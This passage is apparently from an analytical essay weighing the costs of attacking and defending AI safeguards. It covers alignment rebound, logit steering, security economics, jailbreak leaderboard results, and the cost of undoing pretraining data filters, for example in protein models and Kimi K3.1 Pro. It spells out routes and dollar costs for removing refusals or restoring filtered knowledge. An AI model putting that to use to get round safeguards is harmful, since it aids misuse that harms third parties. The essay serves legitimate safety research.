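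The rebound experiments are more persuasive. Ji and colleagues first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a wanted behaviour, either a positive tone in film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples of the wanted behaviour scored better at first, but their scores then fell faster and ended up lower. The fall was initially steep and then levelled off. It was steeper in larger models (the sizes compared were 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining. If that pattern continues, alignment by fine-tuning will become easier to undo as models grow.

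### Objections to the compression account

The theorem supports less than the experiments do. It assumes the model learns from all the data at once, so it ignores the order of training, which matters in practice. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment in which models lost more safety when they were trained on another task after safety training rather than before it. The proof also assumes that probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, an assumption Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

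The direction of the result is also a problem. The paper measures fit by subtracting the compressed length from a constant, so a higher value should mean better compression, but it treats a rising value as a worse fit. As a result, only the experiments support the claim that alignment gets worse. The problem doesn't affect the claim that the alignment data is more sensitive by a factor of about k.

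Size is evidently not the only factor. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) collects evidence that safety can drop within a few training steps, and that the drop depends strongly on the task. Bach and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments partly support elasticity, since the harmless examples that required the largest changes moved models closer to their pretrained versions. But equal numbers of examples had very different effects, and the direction of the required changes correlated only modestly with the direction back to the pretrained model (0.18 to 0.41 in the final layers).

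Rebound works in both directions, and this is the objection that matters most for the cost comparison. Ji and colleagues found this themselves when they trained models toward negative film reviews first and positive ones second. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) extended the finding to misalignment. They trained models on bad answers until the models misbehaved broadly, then removed most of the misbehaviour with a few steps of training on harmless data.

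Their theory divides the effect of fine-tuning into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current state. In the simplest case the rebound force is:

rebound = −p × C(aligned) + (1 − p) × C(misaligned)

Here p is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, and C measures how narrow each group of answers is. A higher C means less varied answers. If both groups are equally narrow, the force is −0.9C on a strongly aligned model (p = 95%) and +0.9C on a strongly misaligned one (p = 5%), so the two forces are equal in size and opposite in direction.

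Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safety data, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety, so developers may be able to make alignment last longer by varying the data. Huang and colleagues also found that models relearn a behaviour faster the more thoroughly they learned it the first time. Restoring lost alignment therefore takes less training, but so does bringing back misbehaviour that a developer thought it had removed. These experiments used models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and limited data, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale.

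If rebound is symmetric, elasticity does not by itself make misalignment take fewer resources than alignment. A practical asymmetry remains, however, because a developer can retrain only the copies it controls, and a user who has removed the safeguards from a private copy has no reason to restore them.

### Steering compared with changing the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards by cheaply modifying those weights. The attack cost is the cost of the cheapest route to a given level of harmful capability. Steering therefore lowers the attack cost only where it is cheaper than every other route to that level, including modifying the weights and using the small unsafe model alone.

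For an open-weight model, the saving from steering is at most F, and it shrinks as the user generates more text. Steering matters more when a user can obtain the large model's logits but not its weights, or has enough memory to run the model but not to train it. It would also matter if developers found safeguards that survive changes to the weights but don't prevent users from adjusting the logits.

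If a model is elastic, it is easier to train out of its alignment. This lowers F, so a user can generate fewer tokens before steering becomes the more expensive choice. Strong evidence for elasticity would therefore support the claim that misalignment is cheap, but it would make small guide models a less important reason for that claim.

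## Attack and defence costs in security economics

Knowing what it costs to steer a model in each direction doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders come out ahead. Economists and computer scientists have studied the same question for banks, software and computer networks since about 2000, in a field called security economics. Its starting point is that an attack pays when its chance of success, p, times its value to the attacker, V, exceeds its cost, C:

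p × V > C

A theft that succeeds half the time and yields $1,000 is worth attempting if it costs less than $500. The gain can include revenge or publicity as well as money, and the cost includes the attacker's time and the risk of punishment.

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a weakness in it. The measure is based on the most capable attacker because the owner isn't protected by other people finding the job harder. In Schechter's example, a system that costs at least $1,000 to break might be strong enough to protect $100 from someone who wants money. A footnote excludes attackers who can spread the $1,000 over ten or more thefts. The cost of a guide pair can be spread in the same way. If a pair costs $1,000 to make and its owner uses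 it for 10,000 answers, that cost comes to ten cents per answer.

### The cheapest route

An attacker can usually choose among several routes to the same goal, so the attack cost is the cost of the cheapest route. Suppose three routes cost 50, 80 and 400. Each row below makes a separate change to this starting case.

| Change | Routes available | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 80, 400 | 50 |
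| Close the route at 50 | 80, 400 | 80 |
| Add a route at 70 | 50, 70, 80, 400 | 50 |
| Add a route at 40 | 40, 50, 80, 400 | 40 |
| Add a route at 70 and close the one at 50 | 70, 80, 400 | 70 |

Closing the cheapest route, at 50, raises the attack cost by only 30, because the attacker moves to the next one, at 80. If success is certain, this increase stops an attacker who values it at 60, but not one who values it at 100. Adding a route at 70 leaves the attack cost unchanged while the route at 50 stays open, but it reduces the benefit of closing that route later from 30 to 20. Adding a route at 40 instead lowers the attack cost by 10.

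Routes also differ in reliability. An attacker who can retry at the same cost should compare routes by cost per attempt divided by success rate. A route that costs 50 per attempt and works half the time costs 100 per success on average, so a route that always works and costs 80 is cheaper.

*The Iterated Weakest Link* describes how fraud in British shops fell after banks introduced cards with chips and PINs. Criminals went on cloning British cards but withdrew the money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, make a similar point about AI that finds software flaws. They cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, 22% with abused login credentials and 16% with phishing. Making flaws cheaper to find does little for an attacker who can already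 get a password for less.

An attacker targeting an open-weight model can steer it, change its weights, write jailbreaks or use a small unsafe model alone, and the cheapest option sets the attack cost. If fine-tuning away the refusals costs 50 and steering costs 70, discovering steering leaves the attack cost at 50. Steering that cost 40 would lower it by 10, even if aligning the model had cost millions. A developer who made steering impossible would raise the attack cost only to that of the next cheapest option, and not at all if fine-tuning was already cheaper.

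### Who pays for security, and how much

Attack costs also depend on how much defenders choose to spend, which may be less than the harm would justify. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) argues that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. When a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the burden of proof was on the bank in the US but on the customer in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. US banks suffered much less fraud although they spent less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) makes the general claim that systems are especially likely to fail when the people guarding them don't bear the losses. An AI developer is in that position when misuse of its model harms strangers.

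Even a company that bears the whole loss shouldn't try to prevent every attack. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled a firm that would lose L in a breach, where v is the chance of a breach if it spends nothing more on security. Spending z lowers that chance to S(z, v), with diminishing returns, and the firm minimises:

total cost = z + S(z, v) × L

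A firm should stop spending on security when another dollar would save only a dollar of expected loss. Suppose a breach would cost $1 million and has a 50% chance of happening, and each $100,000 of security halves that chance. The best budget is about $179,000, or 36% of the $500,000 expected loss, which leaves a 14% chance of a breach.

The 36% is close to an upper limit. If spending reduces the chance of a breach at a constant percentage rate k, the best budget as a share of the expected loss is ln(x)/x, where x = k × v × L. That share never exceeds 1/e, about 37%. Gordon and Loeb proved the same limit for two broad classes of function but left open whether it holds more generally. Shostack + Friends' *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006) describes a 2006 paper in which Jan Willemson challenged the limit. Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm may do best to leave very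 vulnerable information unprotected, because protecting it can cost too much.

Two assumptions limit how far the model applies to AI. It excludes catastrophic losses, and it holds the probability of an attack fixed, whereas real attackers respond to the defences they see.

Protection can also depend on several parties. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by Varian, distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on the parties' total effort, on the least effort any party makes (the weakest link), or on the greatest (the best shot). Anderson and Moore illustrate the weakest link with a besieged medieval city in which each family guards one stretch of the wall, so the laziest family determines how safe the city is. Developers who publish models of similar ability are in much the same position, since an attacker can pick the model with the weakest safeguards. Varian found that the party with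 the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of protection in weakest-link systems. When the parties' costs differ, adding more parties makes such a system less reliable.

### Cryptography and the offence–defence balance

Military strategists call the comparison of attack and defence costs the offence–defence balance. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe it as a comparison of the investment each side needs to win, and credit Glaser and Kaufmann with an early formal version in 1998. One measure is the attack cost divided by the defence cost, so a high ratio favours the defender.

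The ratio is easier to define than to measure. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions the military rule of thumb that an invading force needs to be three times the size of the defending one. Lohn, citing Slayton among others, reports no consensus on whether attackers have the advantage in computer security, although many people believe they do. Cost estimates for offensive operations vary by six orders of magnitude.

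Cryptography shows how far the ratio can favour the defender. Adding one bit to a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine testing a trillion keys a second would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average to find the right one. AES, a widely used cipher, takes about 40% more computation with a 256-bit key than with a 128-bit one, but the longer key multiplies the attacker's search by 3.4 × 10³⁸. These figures assume that the attacker knows no shortcut and can't steal the key, which would take less effort.

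Logit arithmetic has no such multiplier. Steering toward refusal and steering away from it take the same computation per token, so the ratio between them is 1. If the developer doubles the margin, an attacker can double the steering strength without adding computation, and the ratio stays the same. Stronger steering makes the text noisier, which can stop an attack, but nobody can calculate this effect in advance the way a cryptographer calculates the size of a search.

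### Why equal costs can produce unequal outcomes

Varian also modelled a contest between one attacker and one defender, in which the result depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. Steering fits this model fairly well, because the attacker's shift in log-odds subtracts from the developer's. Each side weighs the cost of a unit of effort against the value of winning. If the defender's ratio of cost to value is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter an attack. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort, and the attacker still continues to attack.

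When a unit of effort costs both sides the same, the side with more at stake therefore has the advantage. Suppose each unit costs 1, misuse would cause damage of 100, and the attacker would gain 20. The developer's ratio of cost to stake is 0.01 and the attacker's is 0.05, so the attacker gives up. But if the developer bears only a tenth of the damage, its ratio rises to 0.1 and the attacker has the advantage. The incentives that Anderson described can decide the outcome even when the technology favours neither side.

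An attacker also needs to find only one bug, while a defender has to find that same bug first. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker named Paddy has 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. A defender named Brian has 10 million hours, ten thousand times as many, and by Anderson's account finds 100,000 bugs, which leaves a 90% chance that he misses Paddy's. The stated rates imply that Brian finds only 10,000 bugs and has a 99% chance of missing Paddy's, which makes Anderson's argument stronger.

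Because the number of bugs is finite, a defender with enough resources can eventually find nearly all of them. On the same figures, Brian would need about 4.6 billion hours for a 99% chance of having found Paddy's bug. According to Murphy and Stone, Garfinkel and Dafoe reached a more general conclusion in 2019, that extra investment tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high. That gives software companies some grounds for optimism, but it doesn't apply to steering an open-weight model. Anyone who runs such a model can alter its outputs with logit arithmetic, and the developer can't remove that ability the way it could fix a bug.

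Copying creates a further imbalance. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked from those that need separate effort for each person. An unsafe guide is similar to the first kind, except that its cost is spread over users instead of victims. If one person spends $5,000 making a guide and a thousand people use it, the cost is $5 each. Developers can share a safe guide just as easily, but it protects only the copies whose operators choose to run it. In Varian's terms, protecting every copy of a model is a weakest-link problem, while making an unsafe guide is a best-shot problem because one person's effort serves everyone.

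Defenders normally limit such reuse by discovering the method and repairing the weakness. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, calculated what a secret exploit is worth to a thief who uses it on one victim after another:

value of exploit = (chance of success × loot − chance of conviction × punishment) / chance of discovery and repair

If each theft has an 80% chance of yielding $100 and a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $1,000, the thief expects to gain $70 per theft. If each theft also carries a 5% chance that the flaw is discovered and repaired, the exploit is worth $1,400 in total. At 10%, it is worth $700. A defender who doubles the chance of discovery and repair therefore halves the exploit's value, even without getting better at stopping a theft in progress.

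No developer can repair a copy of a model on someone else's computer. It can publish a safer version, but the old weights still work, so a working attack keeps its value for as long as the model stays useful. Software companies, by contrast, can send out updates. Pesoli and colleagues cite Mozilla's reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had identified 271 bugs for one version of Firefox, and that Mozilla had fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Finding flaws cheaply helps defenders too, as long as they can still change the product.

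### A defender who moves first

The developer of a hosted model keeps that ability and has to decide how much testing and repair to pay for. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyses this decision as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a choice and the attacker sees it before responding. The defender chooses how fast to find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them (a rate m) and how fast to repair the system after a break-in (a rate μ). The attacker then chooses how much effort, a, to put into searching for weaknesses.

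The two sides race to find the same weakness. If r is the attacker's rate of discovery per unit of effort, the chance that the attacker gets there first is ra/(ra + m). A successful attacker gains v per unit of time until the repair, which takes 1/μ on average, and each unit of effort costs c. The attacker's expected payoff is:

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c × a

The first small amount of effort brings in vr/(mμ) per unit, and later effort brings in less. The attacker therefore stays out if even the first effort isn't worth its cost, which happens when:

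m × μ ≥ vr/c

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold, θ. The defender can reach it by finding weaknesses faster, repairing break-ins faster, or both.

Deterrence may still cost more than it saves. Let L be the defender's loss per unit of time during a break-in. If existing defences don't deter the attacker, buying enough to do so is the best choice when raising the discovery rate by one unit costs no more than L/(2θ). A similar condition applies to the cost of faster repair, and meeting either one is enough. In Majumdar and Chavan's main example, L is 8, θ is 4 and the discovery and repair rates both start at 1, so deterrence is best if a unit of discovery costs at most 1 or a unit of repair at most 0.25. If discovery costs 1.5 and repair costs 2, the defender should buy a little of each, which reduces the chance of a break-in from one in two to one in three. If discovery costs at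 least 2 and repair at least 6, the defender should buy nothing.

Raising the attacker's cost lowers the threshold. In another example, deterrence became the best choice once each unit of the attacker's effort cost 0.6, and at a cost of 4 the existing defences were enough on their own. These numbers are illustrative, and Majumdar and Chavan did not estimate them from real attacks.

The model assumes that the attacker can see the defences and pays for the whole search in advance. In a separate part of the analysis, continued testing can eventually cover every attack if the set of possible attacks is finite, each attack stays discoverable, and repairs work and last. The condition on repairs is doubtful for language models, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken their safety. If longer conversations keep making new attacks possible, the defender eventually fixes each one, but others may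 always remain open.

The results apply much less well to published weights. The discovery rate needed for deterrence is θ/μ, where μ is the repair rate, so it grows without limit as repair slows. With θ at 4, a defender that repairs at a rate of 1 needs a discovery rate of 4, but one that repairs at a rate of 0.01 needs 400. For a copy on a stranger's computer, the repair rate is zero. Someone who wants to steer that copy also has little to search for, because the method is already public.

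### Cheap misalignment and costly harm

To cause harm, an attacker needs not only a cooperative model but also computing power, the skill to use its answers and some means of acting on them, and may risk prosecution. If removing a model's refusals costs $100 and everything else costs $50,000, making that removal free would cut the attacker's total cost by only 0.2%.

Cybercrime gives some evidence that these other costs matter. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. They argue that, with so many easy targets, a shortage of skilled attackers and the threat of prosecution must have limited the number of attacks before AI. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) adds that a mass attack has to be profitable on average. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally open its owner's bank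 account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* concludes that many attacks are technically possible but economically infeasible.

Checking answers can also cost more than generating them. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of a confirmed software flaw by adding the costs of generating and checking all the candidates, then dividing by the number that turn out to be real. The same calculation works for dangerous instructions. Suppose an attacker generates 100 answers at $1 each and pays $50 to check each one, and 10 are correct. Each correct answer costs $510, and would still cost $500 if the model ran for free.

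This objection is weakest when the text does the harm by itself, as with harassment or fraudulent messages, because the attacker needs little else. It also weakens as AI takes over skilled work. Murphy and Stone expect AI to replace much of the human labour that has limited cyberattacks. An attacker can launch these from a laptop, whereas making a new biological weapon still requires access to a laboratory. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) also expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, although they think a coordinated effort could eventually reverse that. If a model can supply the skill, preventing the harm depends more on the model's refusals.

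The payoff condition is also a poor guide to how people will act if they don't mind losing money. Schechter and Smith analysed only thieves, who they assumed would avoid attacks with an expected loss, and contrasted them with terrorists. Raising the cost of an attack can still make it more than a terrorist can afford, but it won't make the attack seem less worthwhile.

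## What raises the attacker's cost

Premise 4 of the cost argument is that anyone who wants to steer a model can run the calculation. Whether they can depends mainly on who runs the large model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can read every logit the model computes. A customer of a hosted model gets only what the provider's interface returns, and the provider can inspect the text before sending it.

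### Access to the probabilities

Basic logit arithmetic needs the large model's score for every token in the vocabulary at every step. A provider can return all of those scores, only the highest few, or only the text. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 with a small model trained on recent news, they had log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so they could reorder only those five. That was probably enough for their test, because each answer was a single letter and five tokens can cover most of the options.

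Seeing only the five most likely tokens is much less useful to a user trying to overcome a refusal. Suppose a model gives five different openings of a refusal a combined probability of 99.9%, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.1%. If the user could see the whole distribution, a guide pair that multiplied the odds of an answer by 1,000 would raise its probability to about 50%. If the user sees only the top five tokens, the guide pair can only shift probability among refusals. Limiting the visible probabilities therefore protects models most when they already refuse reliably.

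Steering a hosted model from outside also takes far more requests than ordinary use. The guide pair has to adjust each token before the large model computes the next one, so the user must send back the text so far and ask for one token at a time. For a 200-token question and a 500-token answer, that means 500 requests, in which the large model reads about 225,000 tokens instead of 200. At $1 per million tokens, this costs about 22 cents. That is affordable, but a provider can easily notice 500 nearly identical requests. The provider can also block the method by refusing to continue partly written answers.

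Hiding the large model's probabilities does not stop weak-to-strong search, because the search selects from text the large model generates. But if that model refuses a request 99.9% of the time, independently on each attempt, a user would need 1,000 attempts on average to get one answer, and the provider would see all of them.

Premise 4 in its simple form therefore fails for most hosted models. An attacker is more likely to look for a jailbreak, which doesn't require probabilities.

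### Models with different vocabularies

The simple formula also requires the models to share a vocabulary, since it subtracts a token's logit in one model from the same token's logit in another. If a developer gave a large model a vocabulary that no small model uses, an attacker would have to train a small model on that vocabulary. Anyone could do so with access to the program that splits text into tokens, and Liu and colleagues point out that companies often publish this program even when they keep the model private, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

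*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* removes the condition altogether. Computers store text as bytes, and an ordinary English letter takes one byte. To find the probability of the next byte, a program adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that begin with it. If a model gives "cat" 50%, "car" 20% and "dog" 30%, the next byte is "c" with a probability of 70%. The program can do the same for a model that splits these words into different tokens, so it can apply the steering formula to bytes instead of tokens.

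After the first byte, the text may end in the middle of a token. Models learn from complete tokens and predict badly from fragments, so the method keeps track of every valid sequence of tokens that could have produced the text so far. These sequences differ only near the end of the text, so there are few of them. In the paper's efficiency test, a prompt took 23.5 tokens of computation on average without the method and 24.2 with it. An earlier exact method that didn't rule out invalid sequences would have needed about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens.

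The program does only a little extra work at each byte, but a typical token contains several bytes, so generating text this way is slower than generating it token by token. An unusual vocabulary slows down an attacker who has downloaded the weights, but does little else. It protects a hosted model more, because adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that begin with a given byte requires the whole distribution, not just the five most likely tokens.

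### Screening on hosted models

The operator of a hosted model can apply safety guidance such as SafeDecoding or SecDecoding to every request, and customers can't turn it off. Someone running downloaded weights can leave it out. The same is true of safety classifiers, programs that read requests, answers or both and block those that look dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model itself.

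On a hosted model, a classifier has an advantage over refusal training because it checks the text however the user obtained it. A steered answer has to get past the classifier just as a jailbroken one does.

Screening now takes much less computation than it did. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In January 2026 Anthropic announced a redesigned system that added about 1%. The new system runs a very light check on all traffic, partly by reusing the model's own internal signals, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. For a service that spends $1,000 a day running its model, the old system would add $237 a day and the new one about $10. Steering a 70B model toward safety with two 7B guides would add about $200.

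The results of that spending vary a great deal from company to company. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four hosted models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as methods that succeed on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They combined known techniques at random in 1,000 trials and had experts choose the combinations in 500 more.

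| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random trials | In 500 expert-guided trials | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the combinations that experts chose were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Experts mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more effectively, so $58 may overstate the cost for someone who already knows the subject.

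A model may have a universal jailbreak even if 1,500 trials don't find one. For the two models they failed to break, Timm and colleagues calculated the least that an attacker using their method would probably have to spend. On that basis, breaking the strongest model would cost more than a hundred times as much as breaking the weakest. The tests left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which are more powerful but often more expensive.

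An attacker whose task is within the ability of all four models can choose the cheapest, which costs $58. At that price, they have little reason to run a 70B model and two guides unless privacy from the provider is worth the extra effort.

### What tamper resistance means

Developers who publish weights can't rely on screening, so their safeguards have to be in the weights. Tamper resistance is how much effort an attacker who has the weights needs to remove such a safeguard. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removal burdensome.

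Researchers usually measure the burden in steps of fine-tuning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a formal version:

τ(ε) = the first step at which the average loss on the harmful task is ε or less

The loss measures how badly the model does the task, and ε is the loss that the attacker considers good enough. τ depends on how the attacker trains the model. A developer who wants to guarantee that an attack takes some minimum effort therefore has to find τ for the fastest attack available, because the attacker can choose the easiest route.

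Fine-tuning isn't the only threat to safeguards in a model's weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists steering among the changes they must withstand, along with editing a model, compressing it and merging it with another, but doesn't specify the kind of steering. It concludes that current safeguards typically fail across this range of changes.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

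The safeguard that has best resisted fine-tuning is to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. The developer screens the text used in the first stage of training and discards documents on subjects such as dangerous pathogens. Trying to remove the knowledge after training is less effective, because a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can bring it back.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. An attacker needed up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps on 305 million tokens to recover the knowledge that the filtering had kept out. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents.

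The computation for ten thousand steps is cheap. At six operations per parameter for each token, it comes to about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run takes nearly 10 hours on a single H200, a data-centre processor, and costs about $50. The estimate assumes that the attacker has suitable training text and knows how to fine-tune a model. Finding and checking the text may well cost more than the computation, particularly if the attacker doesn't understand the subject.

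Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering can build durable safeguards when a developer removes an entire field of science or engineering. It does not seem to do so for narrow scientific topics, or for tendencies such as toxicity and refusing harmful requests. They also cite a study in which one filtering method was ineffective for gpt-oss. They leave open whether filtering can separate closely connected skills, such as attacking computer systems and defending them.

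### Filtering in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from words. Developers usually publish these models' weights, and filtering has been the main safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They trained every model on the same amount of data, about 315 billion tokens.

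Filtering weakened the models mainly on viral proteins, and it was more selective in larger models. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, the unfiltered models improved from the smallest size to the largest on both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models achieved 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones.

Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored the lost performance almost completely. For the largest model, full recovery on the basic task of predicting hidden amino acids took between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, or $47 to $79 of processor time. By the same conversion, it would cost about $15 for the 650-million-parameter model and between $1 and $1.50 for the 150-million-parameter one. Restoring the ability to predict mutation effects took less computation. Fine-tuning slightly worsened the models' predictions for non-viral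 proteins, but this loss was roughly a tenth of the gain on viral ones.

The rising compute requirement is somewhat encouraging for developers of larger models. But training the largest model took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, and undoing its filter took less than 0.5% of that. If that ratio held for a model that cost $100 million to train, undoing the filter would cost up to about $400,000, which would deter most individuals but not a well-funded organisation. However, nobody has tested the ratio near that scale, and it rose with model size in these experiments.

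### The dispute over parameterisation

Rosati and colleagues question whether filtering causes the resistance. They object that two sets of weights can compute identical outputs and still respond differently to training.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by b. The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 8, b = 1/8 give identical outputs, because both products are 1. Fine-tuning adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, and a small change in a has an effect proportional to b, and vice versa. After one small step, the product ab changes by an amount proportional to:

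a² + b²

This sum is 2 for the first setting and about 64 for the second. With the same step size, the second setting therefore learns 32 times as fast at first, even though the two give the same outputs. In large language models, too, rescaling certain pairs of weights in opposite directions leaves the outputs unchanged.

Rosati and colleagues applied this idea to O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models. They fine-tuned each model three times, for 293 steps each time, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They then measured accuracy on the training questions and on questions the model hadn't seen.

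| Model | Steps to reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the filtered model eliminated its apparent resistance on the training questions. The slowed version of the unfiltered model looked more resistant than the filtered model, even though its training data was intact. A developer would gain little by releasing such a version, because an attacker could reverse the rescaling with almost no effort.

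The results are less clear on new questions, which are the better test of restored knowledge because a model can memorise the answers to training questions. The filtered model's score rose from 45% to 54% with rescaling, but the unfiltered model reached 60%. With only three runs each, the six-point gap could be chance or a real effect of filtering.

The experiment was also short. O'Brien and colleagues tested fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than thirty times as many. The exact relation between rescaling and learning speed holds for plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, but other methods need separate analysis. The paper's introduction suggests that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance, but its detailed discussion limits that conclusion to the runs and number of steps tested.

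The theoretical part of the paper is stronger. It shows that removing information about harmful material from a model doesn't guarantee that an attacker will need many training steps to teach it. Rosati and colleagues construct an example in which a model's final layer is blank but the general features beneath it are intact. The model's outputs contain no information about the harmful task, yet a single training step can restore the ability. A model that knows a lot of ordinary biology may similarly need little help to learn the dangerous part. The argument doesn't show that real filtered models recover this quickly.

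Whichever of the two October papers is right, the computation is cheap. It costs less than $100 if O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 10,000 steps is correct, and even less if Rosati and colleagues are right.

Actively suppressing the knowledge might improve on filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and periodically interrupted the training with gradient ascent on the unwanted material. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. To make a 1-billion-parameter model match an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as after filtering alone. If a factor of 20 also applied to O'Brien and colleagues' model, the $50 run would cost $1,000. But the token counts still come from particular fine-tuning attacks, and a different attack might be faster.

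### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has made the largest recent attempt to limit what a published model can do. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more computation spent on the later stages of training.

Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as this later training expanded. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced the skill to security material in the general text used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It also trained a version without these removals, so the two can be compared directly.

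Moonshot's in-house test gives the model the source code of real software with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program. The version with no data removed solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81%. Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Most of the skill apparently came with the general coding ability that Moonshot wanted to keep, the difficulty Casper and colleagues anticipated.

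No one seems to have published a test of how much fine-tuning would restore the missing skill. It may take less than undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter, because Moonshot made its removals in the later stages of training, and whatever Kimi K3 learned about security in the first stage is probably still in the weights. An attacker also has little to gain from restoring the skill. Full restoration would add about 9.5 points on this test, and Constantin reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek already scores 85.7%, so switching to that model would gain half of those points without any training.

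These figures are consistent with Moonshot's stated aim. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". To meet that aim, the removals only had to keep the model behind the best hosted models in cyber capability, even if it could still carry out attacks.

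The model's size may be a greater obstacle than the removals. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 5.6 terabytes at 16-bit precision. Holding them takes the memory of 70 H100 processors, which would cost $280 an hour to rent at $4 an hour each. Compressed versions need less memory, and an attacker can split the cost with others or use a company that rents out access to the model. But fine-tuning a model this large takes more memory than running it, so steering may have a larger cost advantage here than it does for a 70B model.

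### Which defences affect steering

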